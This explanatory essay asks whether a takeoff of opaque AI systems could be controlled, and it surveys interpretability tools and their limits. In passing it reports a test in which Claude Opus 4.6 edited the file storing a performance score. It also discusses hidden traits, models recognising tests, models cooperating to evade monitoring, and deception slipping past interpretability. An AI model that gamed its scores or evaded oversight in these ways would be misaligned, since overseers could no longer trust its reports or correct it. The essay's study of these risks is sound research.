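# Opaque AI systems and the possibility of a controllable takeoff

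## The question and the argument behind it

An AI system is opaque to the extent that people cannot tell from its internal structure what it computes, why, and toward what ends. The leading AI systems of 2026 are highly opaque, and the companies that build them now use them to help build the next ones. Researchers have long asked what would happen if that process sped up until AI went quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some think people could keep such a process on a course they chose. Others think the result would be more or less arbitrary if the systems were opaque.

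### Systems that nobody designed in detail

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights. Text or an image enters as a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and passes on the sum after a simple adjustment, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. Each later layer does the same with the results of the layer before it. In a language model, the last layer gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Once engineers have fixed the layout of the layers, the weights determine what the network does. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 had 175 billion weights.

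Nobody sets those numbers by hand. Engineers start with random weights, run the network on some examples and measure with one number, the loss *L*, how far its output missed. Calculus gives, for each weight *w*, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the training program moves the weight a little that way:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The program repeats this update a great many times. Later rounds of training use other scores, such as whether code runs or whether people preferred an answer, but adjust the weights in much the same way.

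Developers choose a network's architecture, training data and training objective, but not the method by which the network comes to score well. The loss depends only on outputs, so if two sets of weights give the same outputs on the training examples, it scores them equally, even if one is easier for a person to follow or would behave better in situations the examples leave out. A trained network can therefore have a hidden trait, meaning a disposition or goal that its developers have not detected. Developers can read every weight but mostly cannot explain what the weights mean. This opacity comes in several kinds and degrees.

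### An explosion, and who controls it

*RSI Is the New AGI*, an overview from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the idea of self-improving AI to the British mathematician I. J. Good. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

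Recursive self-improvement is now the usual name for the loop Good described, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones. One turn of the loop is a generation. Takeoff is the period when AI capability rises quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it. A loop need not produce a takeoff, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Economists and AI forecasters have built growth models to study when it would.

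Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up the problem of control in December 2008, in an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In what Yudkowsky considered the default case, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that becomes able to improve itself haphazardly. Its changes help on balance, but some may shift its goals in ways nobody intended, which he called value drift. Eventually the AI becomes clever enough to guarantee that further changes preserve its goals, and from then on it keeps whatever goals it has. In the case he hoped for, the builders understand the design so deeply that the AI is guaranteed never to make a change that might alter its values, even over a billion changes in a row. This guarantee covers the internal criterion by which the AI chooses actions, not the consequences of those actions.

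The argument depends heavily on a takeoff involving as many as a billion changes. If each change leaves the goals intact with probability 1 − ε, independently of the others, the chance that they survive *n* changes is (1 − ε)^*n*. With a billion changes, an error rate of one in a billion leaves only a 37 percent chance of ending with the original goals, and no ordinary test could establish an error rate that low. With ten changes, an error rate of one in a thousand gives a 99 percent chance. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and permanent, so it no longer applies if somebody, or the AI itself, can notice an error and undo it.

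Time matters for the same reason. Hanson pointed out that if a takeoff lasted two years and became visible after the first, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but has been done before.

Both of Yudkowsky's cases assume that a system's goals have some definite form, which a change can preserve or spoil. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), asked what a "controlled intelligence explosion" would require, and noted that an opaque design may have no clear slot for goals. A programmer may then have no single place to specify what the system should pursue, or to check later whether it still pursues it. They conceded that a transparent design may lack such a slot too. For example, a company's rulebook could be legible throughout and state no aim, while its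 rules together lead the company toward something their writers never intended. A careful reader might work out where the rules lead, but would find no line that states this aim and could be edited to change it. Opacity therefore makes control harder, but removing it would not be enough to make control easy.

### Why the question is now practical

In the 2008 picture, a program edits itself, whereas AI companies in 2026 use one model to help train another. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*. The paper defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet". In this version of the loop, training still produces the successor. An AI that prepares the data and writes the training code is in roughly the same position as the human engineers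 before it, because it chooses the conditions and the training procedure finds the weights. Handing the engineers' work to an AI doesn't by itself make the resulting model easier for people or the AI to understand.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully on its own. The figures come from about 15,000 tasks in internal records. Claude models did the grading, which is a reason to trust the direction of the trend more than the exact percentage.

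OpenAI reports something similar. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without help, twice the share in March. Success varied widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

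The length of tasks that models can complete is also growing quickly. The evaluation group METR tracks this with the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model succeeds at it in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models.

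None of these figures directly shows how much faster AI itself is improving. The best outside evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR staff wrote after working inside the company for eleven weeks. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The benchmark index behind the estimate gives 1.9 times for Anthropic's models, but only 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence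 that METR found most informative.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

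People disagree about that "if". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, though he regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Ethan Mollick, a business scholar quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account.

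Anthropic's own evidence on its models' research judgement is mixed. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Its best model in April 2026 beat the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model in November 2025. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better than the researcher only about 20 percent of the time. Humans still do most of the work of picking the right problem and judging which results to trust.

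As long as people remain in the loop, they limit the pace. If they keep a tenth of the work and AI makes the rest instantaneous, the whole process runs only ten times faster, an instance of Amdahl's law. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck once Claude began producing so much code. The bottleneck is a problem for anyone who wants a takeoff to stay under control, because the slow part is people checking the work, and a company in a hurry has a reason to cut back on checking.

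### The pessimistic argument

The case for thinking that opacity rules out control has four premises.

1. The systems that take off will be opaque. The strongest systems come from training, which does not select for readable weights, and a company that stopped to understand each model before it built the next could lose its lead to one that didn't.

2. Self-improvement carries hidden traits forward and enlarges them. A model that writes training data, code and tests for its successor can pass on dispositions that nobody has noticed, and each successor has more influence over the next generation than the last one had. Anthropic itself lists compounding misalignment among the possible futures.

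3. Testing and correction from outside cannot keep up. People can test a system's behaviour without reading its weights, but tests take time, and the time between generations may shrink. A capable model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

4. What an opaque process produces is arbitrary relative to what people want. Many different goals would lead a system to score well in training. If nobody can see which of them it acquired, nothing ties the outcome to the one its makers hoped for.

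The pessimist concludes from these claims that nobody can control a takeoff of opaque systems. Control here means that people can set the takeoff's pace and direction and stop it.

The argument depends on all of its premises. If researchers learned to interpret the systems in time, they could find a hidden trait and train it out. If hidden traits tended to disappear from one generation to the next, overlooking a few would do limited harm. And if behavioral tests caught the dangerous traits, nobody would need to interpret the weights, just as aviation authorities can license pilots without knowing how a pilot's brain works.

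The claim about arbitrariness is what makes losing control of a takeoff look disastrous, though people could lose control whether or not the claim is true. Companies train their models on an enormous amount of human writing and then reward behaviour that people approve of. This might instil roughly decent goals even though nobody can verify them, in which case a takeoff that no one controls could still end well. Few people would want to rely on this, but the possibility means that "uncontrolled" and "arbitrary" are charges that need separate evidence.

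All four premises can also be true to different degrees. A model may be partly readable, a trait may grow slowly or only under certain kinds of training, and tests may catch most problems but miss a few. To conclude that control is impossible, strong versions of the premises on opacity, hidden traits and testing must all be true at once, at the takeoff's actual speed. A partly readable system leaves time for a good deal of checking if its successor arrives in a year, but very little if it arrives in a week.

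## What makes an AI system opaque

### Opaque to whom, and when

The same process can be clear to one person and opaque to another. The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) built this into the definition that most later writers start from, in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time *t* if X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at *t*. An element is relevant, roughly, if X needs it to judge whether the result is sound. This varies from person to person, since one mathematician may need to check a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to need checking.

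Humphreys also defined a stronger condition. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He thought most computer simulations were essentially opaque to humans, because no person or group could examine and justify every step of the computation.

Taken literally, the basic definition makes almost everything opaque to almost everyone, because missing one relevant element is enough. Humphreys left readers to define partial and full opacity, and San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. One practical way to measure an AI system's opacity is by how long a competent team would need to answer a given question about it. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) includes time in its paraphrase of Humphreys, calling a process opaque when the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the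 steps of the process soon enough. By that standard, an unchanged model becomes more opaque as the time between generations shrinks.

It is less obvious that neural networks are essentially opaque. Humphreys conceded that new mathematics might give exact solutions to equations that scientists can now solve only by brute computation, and that the opacity would then disappear. People would not need to read the billions of steps, because they would have a shorter route to the same answer. Interpretability researchers hope to find a similar route for neural networks. To show what is missing without one, Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who said that a computer could follow every molecule in a glass of water, but nobody could find the turbulence or the temperature in the resulting mountain of tape.

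Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limits of the people studying them. If he is right, a smarter reader, such as an AI assigned to explain another AI, would not automatically remove it.

### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine "thinks"* distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company may keep its system secret, the people who use the system may lack the training to read it, or the system may work in a way that does not fit human reasoning. The third arises because training adjusts an enormous number of quantities at once without giving any of them a meaning a person would recognise. As *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* points out, Burrell never defines opacity, but the third source is close to what Humphreys had in mind.

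The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets secrecy and lack of training aside and asks what can baffle even a system's skilled makers. She separates three things they might know:

- **The algorithm.** Functional transparency means knowing the high-level rules by which the system turns an input into an output.
- **Its realisation in code.** Structural transparency means knowing how the program, as written, carries out those rules.
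- **A particular run.** Run transparency means knowing what happened on one occasion, with that hardware and that data.

People can have any of these without the others. Cosmologists working on a large sky survey knew which mathematical model they wanted to compute, and ran it in two standard software packages. They discovered coding errors that the field had not known about only when they compared the results. Even flawless code can give a wrong answer on a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics.

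Creel's scheme also corrects an earlier idea of Humphreys's. According to a review of his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Humphreys counted a computation as opaque when it ran too fast for people to follow or when no explicit algorithm linked its inputs to its outputs. Creel replies that speed is irrelevant. Every calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, but people can examine the code and the logs afterwards. The difficulty comes from the size of the computation and the way its steps interact. A person may be able to check each step and still not understand how the steps together produce the result.

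Machine learning involves two algorithms. One is the training procedure, whose central rule fits on a single line. The other is whatever method the network has learned by the end of training, which is the opaque one.

### Four hard cases

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a computer program to evolve an electronic circuit. The circuit occupied a 100-cell corner of a chip whose cells can be rewired by software. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and which neighbours it took input from. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by putting out five volts for one and zero for the other. It had no clock and its cells reacted in a few nanoseconds, yet it had to measure periods about 100,000 times longer, which many people thought impossible.

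The program began with fifty random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones and scored how much the average output differed between the two frequencies. It then kept the best string unchanged and made the other 49 strings of the next generation by recombining and mutating strings, favouring those with high scores. The best circuit in the first generation put out five volts whatever the tone. By generation 3,500 the behaviour looked perfect apart from rare spikes, which were gone by about generation 4,100. Thompson stopped the run at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

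Thompson then tried to find out how the circuit worked. He traced every connection that could lead to the output, which ruled out about half the cells and wires. Next he froze cells at constant values, keeping them frozen if performance did not suffer. Some cells had no connecting path to the output, yet freezing them hurt performance. He suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

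Thompson could read all 1,800 bits and knew what each one meant on the chip's diagram. But the diagram showed only logic gates, and the circuit relied on the physics of the transistors inside them. A process that scores only the output will keep anything that works, whether or not it appears in the designers' description. Still, the circuit was not completely opaque, because the freezing experiments showed which cells it needed, though not what those cells were doing.

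Programs that people write by hand can also be opaque, and climate models are an example. Scientists build them over many years by joining submodels of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation, and patching the whole until it runs properly. Creel, drawing on work by Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, describes these patches as kludges, local fixes with no theoretical reason behind them. After enough kludges, nobody can say exactly what algorithm the whole model carries out.

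Faults in other large programs can be easier to explain. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply to an optimistic essay by the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, gives the example of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. If it reliably does something odd, its developers can usually explain why, often within minutes. This is compatible with the trouble in cosmology and climate science, because explaining a fault that somebody has noticed is much easier than establishing that no others exist. The cosmologists' errors went unnoticed until a second program gave a different answer. For a takeoff, finding unnoticed faults is the more important task, since a hidden trait is by definition one that nobody has noticed.

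A huge decision tree is opaque in a different way. It is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. A tree twenty questions deep can have about a million (2^20) endings. Following one case takes only twenty steps, so any single prediction passes the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's test, which requires that a person can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Reading the whole tree at a minute per ending would take about two years of nonstop reading. Creel objects to such tests because tracing one path, perhaps the easiest, tells a person little about the rest.

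A computer could help, for instance by listing every ending in the tree that results in a refused loan. The list would show exactly what the tree does. But if a training program had picked the questions and they followed no pattern that people could recognise, the list might not explain why the tree does it.

A trained network is worse on both counts. GPT-3 performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each piece of text it processes, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need more than 5,000 years to produce a single piece. There is also no short path to follow, because almost all the weights are used every time. Creel notes that even someone who traced every neuron's response to an image and correctly predicted the network's answer might not know why the network succeeds or how much each neuron contributed.

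Byrnes guesses that if a language model reliably outputs "apple" after some prompt, it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why it didn't output "banana". Kaj Sotala, commenting on Byrnes's post, expected a rigorous toolkit for such questions in less than ten years. By either estimate, the network is much harder to understand than the Linux kernel, and the explanation would come too late for anyone who must decide this month whether to let a model train its successor.

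### Weights, reasoning, goals and development

People might want to understand a system's weights, how it reasoned during a particular task, what goals it has, or how it came to be built. Any of these can be opaque even when the others are fairly clear.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reader can often follow it in minutes, even without understanding the weights that produced it. But the record is incomplete, because the network computes every word through many layers of internal numbers, and the reasoning it does there, called latent reasoning, need not appear in the text. A chain of thought is therefore most useful when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing things down and the text reflects the reasoning that led to the answer.

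A network's goals can also be hard to identify. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another critic of Belrose and Pope, stresses the difference between knowing what people want and caring about it. In Soares (2023), *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, he assumes that advanced AI will know what people want. So if researchers found an excellent model of human values in a network, they would still have to find out whether the network used it to choose its actions or only to predict what people would say.

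An AI may also have no separate goal to find. Byrnes argues that in a language model, expecting the next word to be "a" and wanting it to be "a" are not clearly different. He thinks future AI may work more like a brain, in which case its code would keep expectations and desires separate. Belrose basically denies that brains separate the two, since people's beliefs and desires get mixed up all the time. If she is right, a brain-like design would not by itself make an AI's goals easier to find.

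The development process can become opaque even if every document in it is readable, as Anthropic's code-review bottleneck shows. If reviewers can carefully check *R* lines a day and AI writes *W*, then when *W* exceeds *R*, at least 1 − *R*/*W* of the code goes without a careful reading. If the two start out equal and AI output then grows tenfold while review capacity stays the same, at least 90 percent of the new code is not carefully read. Large projects have long been too big for any one person to understand fully, but normally somebody has understood each part, whereas AI-written code may have parts that no human has read.

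In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) argues that the leading companies intend to go much further in this direction. She cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally rose a hundredfold in six months. She expects people to end up reading AI-written reports about AI-run experiments, with each report arriving before they have finished the last. This is a forecast in an article arguing for regulation, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whom she quotes, also says that results become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

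*Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) argues that the best way to make a system transparent depends on why it is opaque. The same is true of AI development. More reviewers or a slower pace would help people read code that now goes unread, but would not make a model's weights easier to interpret. Publication would help when information is kept secret, such as the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. A company can also have AI review AI-written code, but people then have to trust a reviewer whose weights they cannot interpret either.

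### Are networks really white boxes?

*AI is easy to control*, a 2023 essay by Belrose and Pope, rejects much of this worry and puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. One of its main arguments is that AIs are white boxes, because researchers can read and change every number in them, while brains are black boxes. If people could do the same to a brain, the essay argues, they could calculate which changes to its synapses would produce the behaviour they wanted. Parents and teachers have only example, reward and punishment, yet most children still turn out reasonably well.

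Soares answered that there is "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding" them. Pope replied in the comments that this missed his and Belrose's point, which was that optimisation works better with access to a system's internals, even if the people doing the optimising have no idea how the system works.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about terminology. Byrnes proposed dropping the terms "white box" and "black box" and agreeing instead that explaining a language model's output may take decades, but that developers can inspect all of its weights and train them directly, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. He thought neither of these facts was enough to make anyone an optimist or a pessimist.

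Access to a network's weights and intermediate results is still very useful. Suppose developers wanted to know how each of GPT-3's 175 billion weights affected the loss. If they could only observe outputs, they would have to nudge the weights one at a time and rerun the network 175 billion times. Because they know every weight and every intermediate result, they can use backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards from the output and finds all the effects at once, with about as much computation as two more runs. Thompson's breeding program could only score whole circuits, and it took about 250,000 trials to set 1,800 bits.

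Training can adjust weights precisely, but only where they affect the loss. Belrose and Pope claim that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, training would tend to dismantle the plan, because the circuitry behind it could be used to improve the score instead. This is plausible for circuitry that is active during training. But if a disposition stays inactive on every training example, changing the weights that serve only that disposition does not affect the loss, so their gradient is zero and training does not change them. Byrnes notes that people can similarly harbour a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it, though he suspects that this is because brains learn by a cruder method than gradient descent.

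Access also lets researchers experiment on a network. They can switch off part of it and see what changes, as Thompson did when he froze his cells, or edit the weights directly. They can also make exact copies and run the model from the same state a thousand times, changing one word each time. Thompson's circuit might not have worked as well when copied, because its behaviour depended on the physics of a particular piece of silicon, whereas a network's weights specify its calculation almost completely. If developers notice that a training run has gone wrong, they can return to an earlier copy.

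Byrnes points out that if an AI keeps learning while it works, its weights change, so earlier results from such experiments describe a system that no longer exists. Belrose replies in the comments on Byrnes's post that researchers could let the copies learn too, in different environments, and watch what happens to them. That should work well for a few days of learning. But Byrnes is more concerned about values that shift over years, and no company racing to release a model will spend years watching copies of it.

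Soares agrees that access will probably lead to understanding eventually. But he argues that researchers who learn how a network works will also see where its design is wasteful, and he strongly expects them to find ways to make it more capable before they learn how to give it good goals. He worries that interpretability would then speed up the process it was supposed to help control. He gives no evidence for this order, which could differ from one discovery to the next.

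Belrose and Pope are confident about the long run because they think each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, up to very high levels of capability. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the same comments that their conclusion follows if each generation can ensure that the next is aligned, meaning that it has the goals people intended. It does not clearly follow if people only contain each generation with monitoring and other safeguards, because the models might cooperate until the work became too hard for humans to oversee. Developers would have the same access to a successor trained in the same way, since it would also be a file of numbers they could copy, edit and train. But an explanation of the old model may not fit the new one, in which case people would have to work out another before the next successor arrived.

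## How much of today's AI can be read

### From neurons to features

Most of the tools for explaining a new model come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer the calculation inside a network. Early researchers studied single neurons, the units that make up each layer. In networks that recognise images, they found neurons that responded to wheels or whole cars. Language models were harder to interpret this way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that a few neurons had an obvious meaning, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of words and concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

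Researchers therefore look for combinations of neurons. As a model processes a piece of text, the outputs of a layer form a list of numbers, *h*, known as an activation. A separate network, a sparse autoencoder, learns a long dictionary of fixed patterns *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and rebuilds each activation from them:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

Its training penalises both the error in the sum and the use of many patterns at once, so nearly all the amounts *a* are zero for any one piece of text. Researchers call these patterns features. A person or another AI labels a feature after reading the passages where it is most active. Some labels are subtle, such as "genres of music that express discontent".

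This training does not reward features for being readable, so the autoencoder would score just as well with patterns that nobody could name, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Researchers have found empirically that many features do have a recognisable meaning, but this may not hold for the next architecture. The dictionaries are also far from complete. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the company had found about 3 percent of the model's concepts at most.

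### Tracing a circuit

A list of concepts doesn't explain how a model combines them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. In one example they gave it the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might simply have memorised the phrase. They found out in four steps:

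1. They trained a substitute for part of the model. This "cross-layer transcoder" imitates the layers that process information at each position in the text, but does so with 30 million features in place of neurons. The researchers left the attention layers, which move information between positions, as they were. Wherever the imitation was wrong, they added a correction that nobody can interpret.
2. They calculated how strongly each active feature pushed each later feature up or down on this one prompt, and discarded the features that hardly mattered. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the route from the prompt to the answer.
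3. They grouped related features by hand, for instance putting everything to do with Texas together.
4. They changed the activity of these groups in the original model and checked whether its answers changed as the graph predicted.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin". The graph also showed a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they then replaced the Texas activity with California features, found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

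The swap is good evidence because the researchers used the substitute to make a prediction that came true in the original. But the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Each graph also takes a lot of human work. At that rate, people could investigate a handful of suspicious answers from a new model, but could not survey everything it might do.

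The substitute can also misrepresent how the original model works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a toy logic network whose true workings were known. A transcoder could match the network's outputs while turning a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step links. The usual penalty on active features can encourage this error. In the Dallas case, it would have produced a graph that led straight from Dallas to Austin and left Texas out. The paper also offers preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models, where two kinds of transcoder sometimes produced sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. Swap experiments can expose some of these errors.

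### Plain-English readings

Two methods from 2026 need much less labour for each prompt. The first is the natural language autoencoder, introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a few short passages of English, and the reconstructor produces an estimate *ĥ* of the activation from the English alone. Training rewards the pair for making the squared error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small.

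The method helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The verbalizer's English descriptions mentioned the other language well before the model began writing in it, and in one case they suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers followed this lead and found a batch of faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

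The descriptions also contain false details. For example, if a text mentions a dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king who does not appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Their autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8 at recovering activations, where 0 means guessing the average activation every time and 1 means perfect recovery.

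Šekrst and Geld object that even perfect recovery would show only that a description identifies an activation. A library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents, and a description could lead the reconstructor to the right numbers while misstating what they do in the model. Experiments on the model can help check this. Claude Opus 4.6, asked for a rhyme to "grab it", appeared to plan the word "rabbit" before starting the next line. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the English description to fit "mouse" instead, turned the edit back into numbers and added these to the model's activity. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This suggests that the description captured something that influenced the rhyme, but not reliably enough to count as a full account of the plan.

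The second method, the Jacobian lens, appears in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how much each output would change if each internal number changed slightly. Researchers use it to find, for every word in the vocabulary, the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to use that word later. They can then list the words whose patterns are active at a given moment, even if the model never writes them.

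When the researchers gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. These word patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, yet deleting the active ones almost eliminated its multi-step reasoning. The model could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

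This is some of the best evidence against the claim that advanced models are unreadable. An elaborate plan to deceive people would presumably need multi-step reasoning, which seems to depend on the part of the network that the lens can read. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that stored the score. The pattern for "manipulation" was active as it typed the false numbers.

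But a hidden trait doesn't have to involve a plan. Anthropic also gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in good Spanish when asked to. Well-practised skills can bypass the readable patterns. A tendency to write slightly insecure code might show up in the lens if the model reasons about it each time, but perhaps not if training has made it a habit.

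### Reliable by 2027?

Amodei hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In April 2025 he said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal for 2027 was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems". He thought that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. By his estimates, such AI could arrive years before the full scan, so he wanted companies to spend more on interpretability and governments to use export controls to gain time.

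Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, used to see interpretability as the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, while faking its internal processing seems much harder. In 2025 he explained that he had changed his mind because the tools miss things, and researchers have no known correct answers against which to measure how much. Most importantly, finding no sign of deception does not show that there is none. If a model has a billion features and researchers understand 99 percent of them, ten million remain, and these may include the dangerous ones.

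Nanda still wanted people to use interpretability as one safeguard among several. Suppose behavioural tests miss one dangerous model in ten and a monitor of the model's internal activity misses half. Together they miss one in twenty if their failures are independent, and more if they tend to miss the same models.

Amodei and Nanda were partly applying different standards. Amodei hoped for a tool that could detect most problems, while Nanda thought neither interpretability nor outside testing would provide near-certain protection against superintelligence. A tool could do what Amodei hoped and still fall well short of near-certainty. Catching most problems would be a great success for an ordinary product, but it is less reassuring in a takeoff, where one missed trait could pass into every later generation.

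At the end of 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems that people must solve for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, to go well. The team would measure its progress with tasks that have objective answers and that it can try on today's models. It had spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately, without learning whether this made the autoencoders more useful. In one practical test, the team had expected a classifier built on readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda pointed to work at Anthropic in which simply adjusting a model's activity had been more effective than more complex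 methods.

Some researchers thought the new approach gave up too much, because scientific breakthroughs often come from curiosity with no application in mind. Others replied that most progress is incremental.

Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team had shifted substantially from the long-term project of fully understanding networks to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now investigates why models misbehave and tries to catch misbehaviour as it happens. This shift does not formally abandon Amodei's 2027 goal, but a comment by his colleague Evan Hubinger suggests that the goal is not close. Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September that auditing was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques,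 possibly based on interpretability (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Behind the Curtain*). *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey published in November by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), concludes that it is still unclear whether current methods can deal with the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

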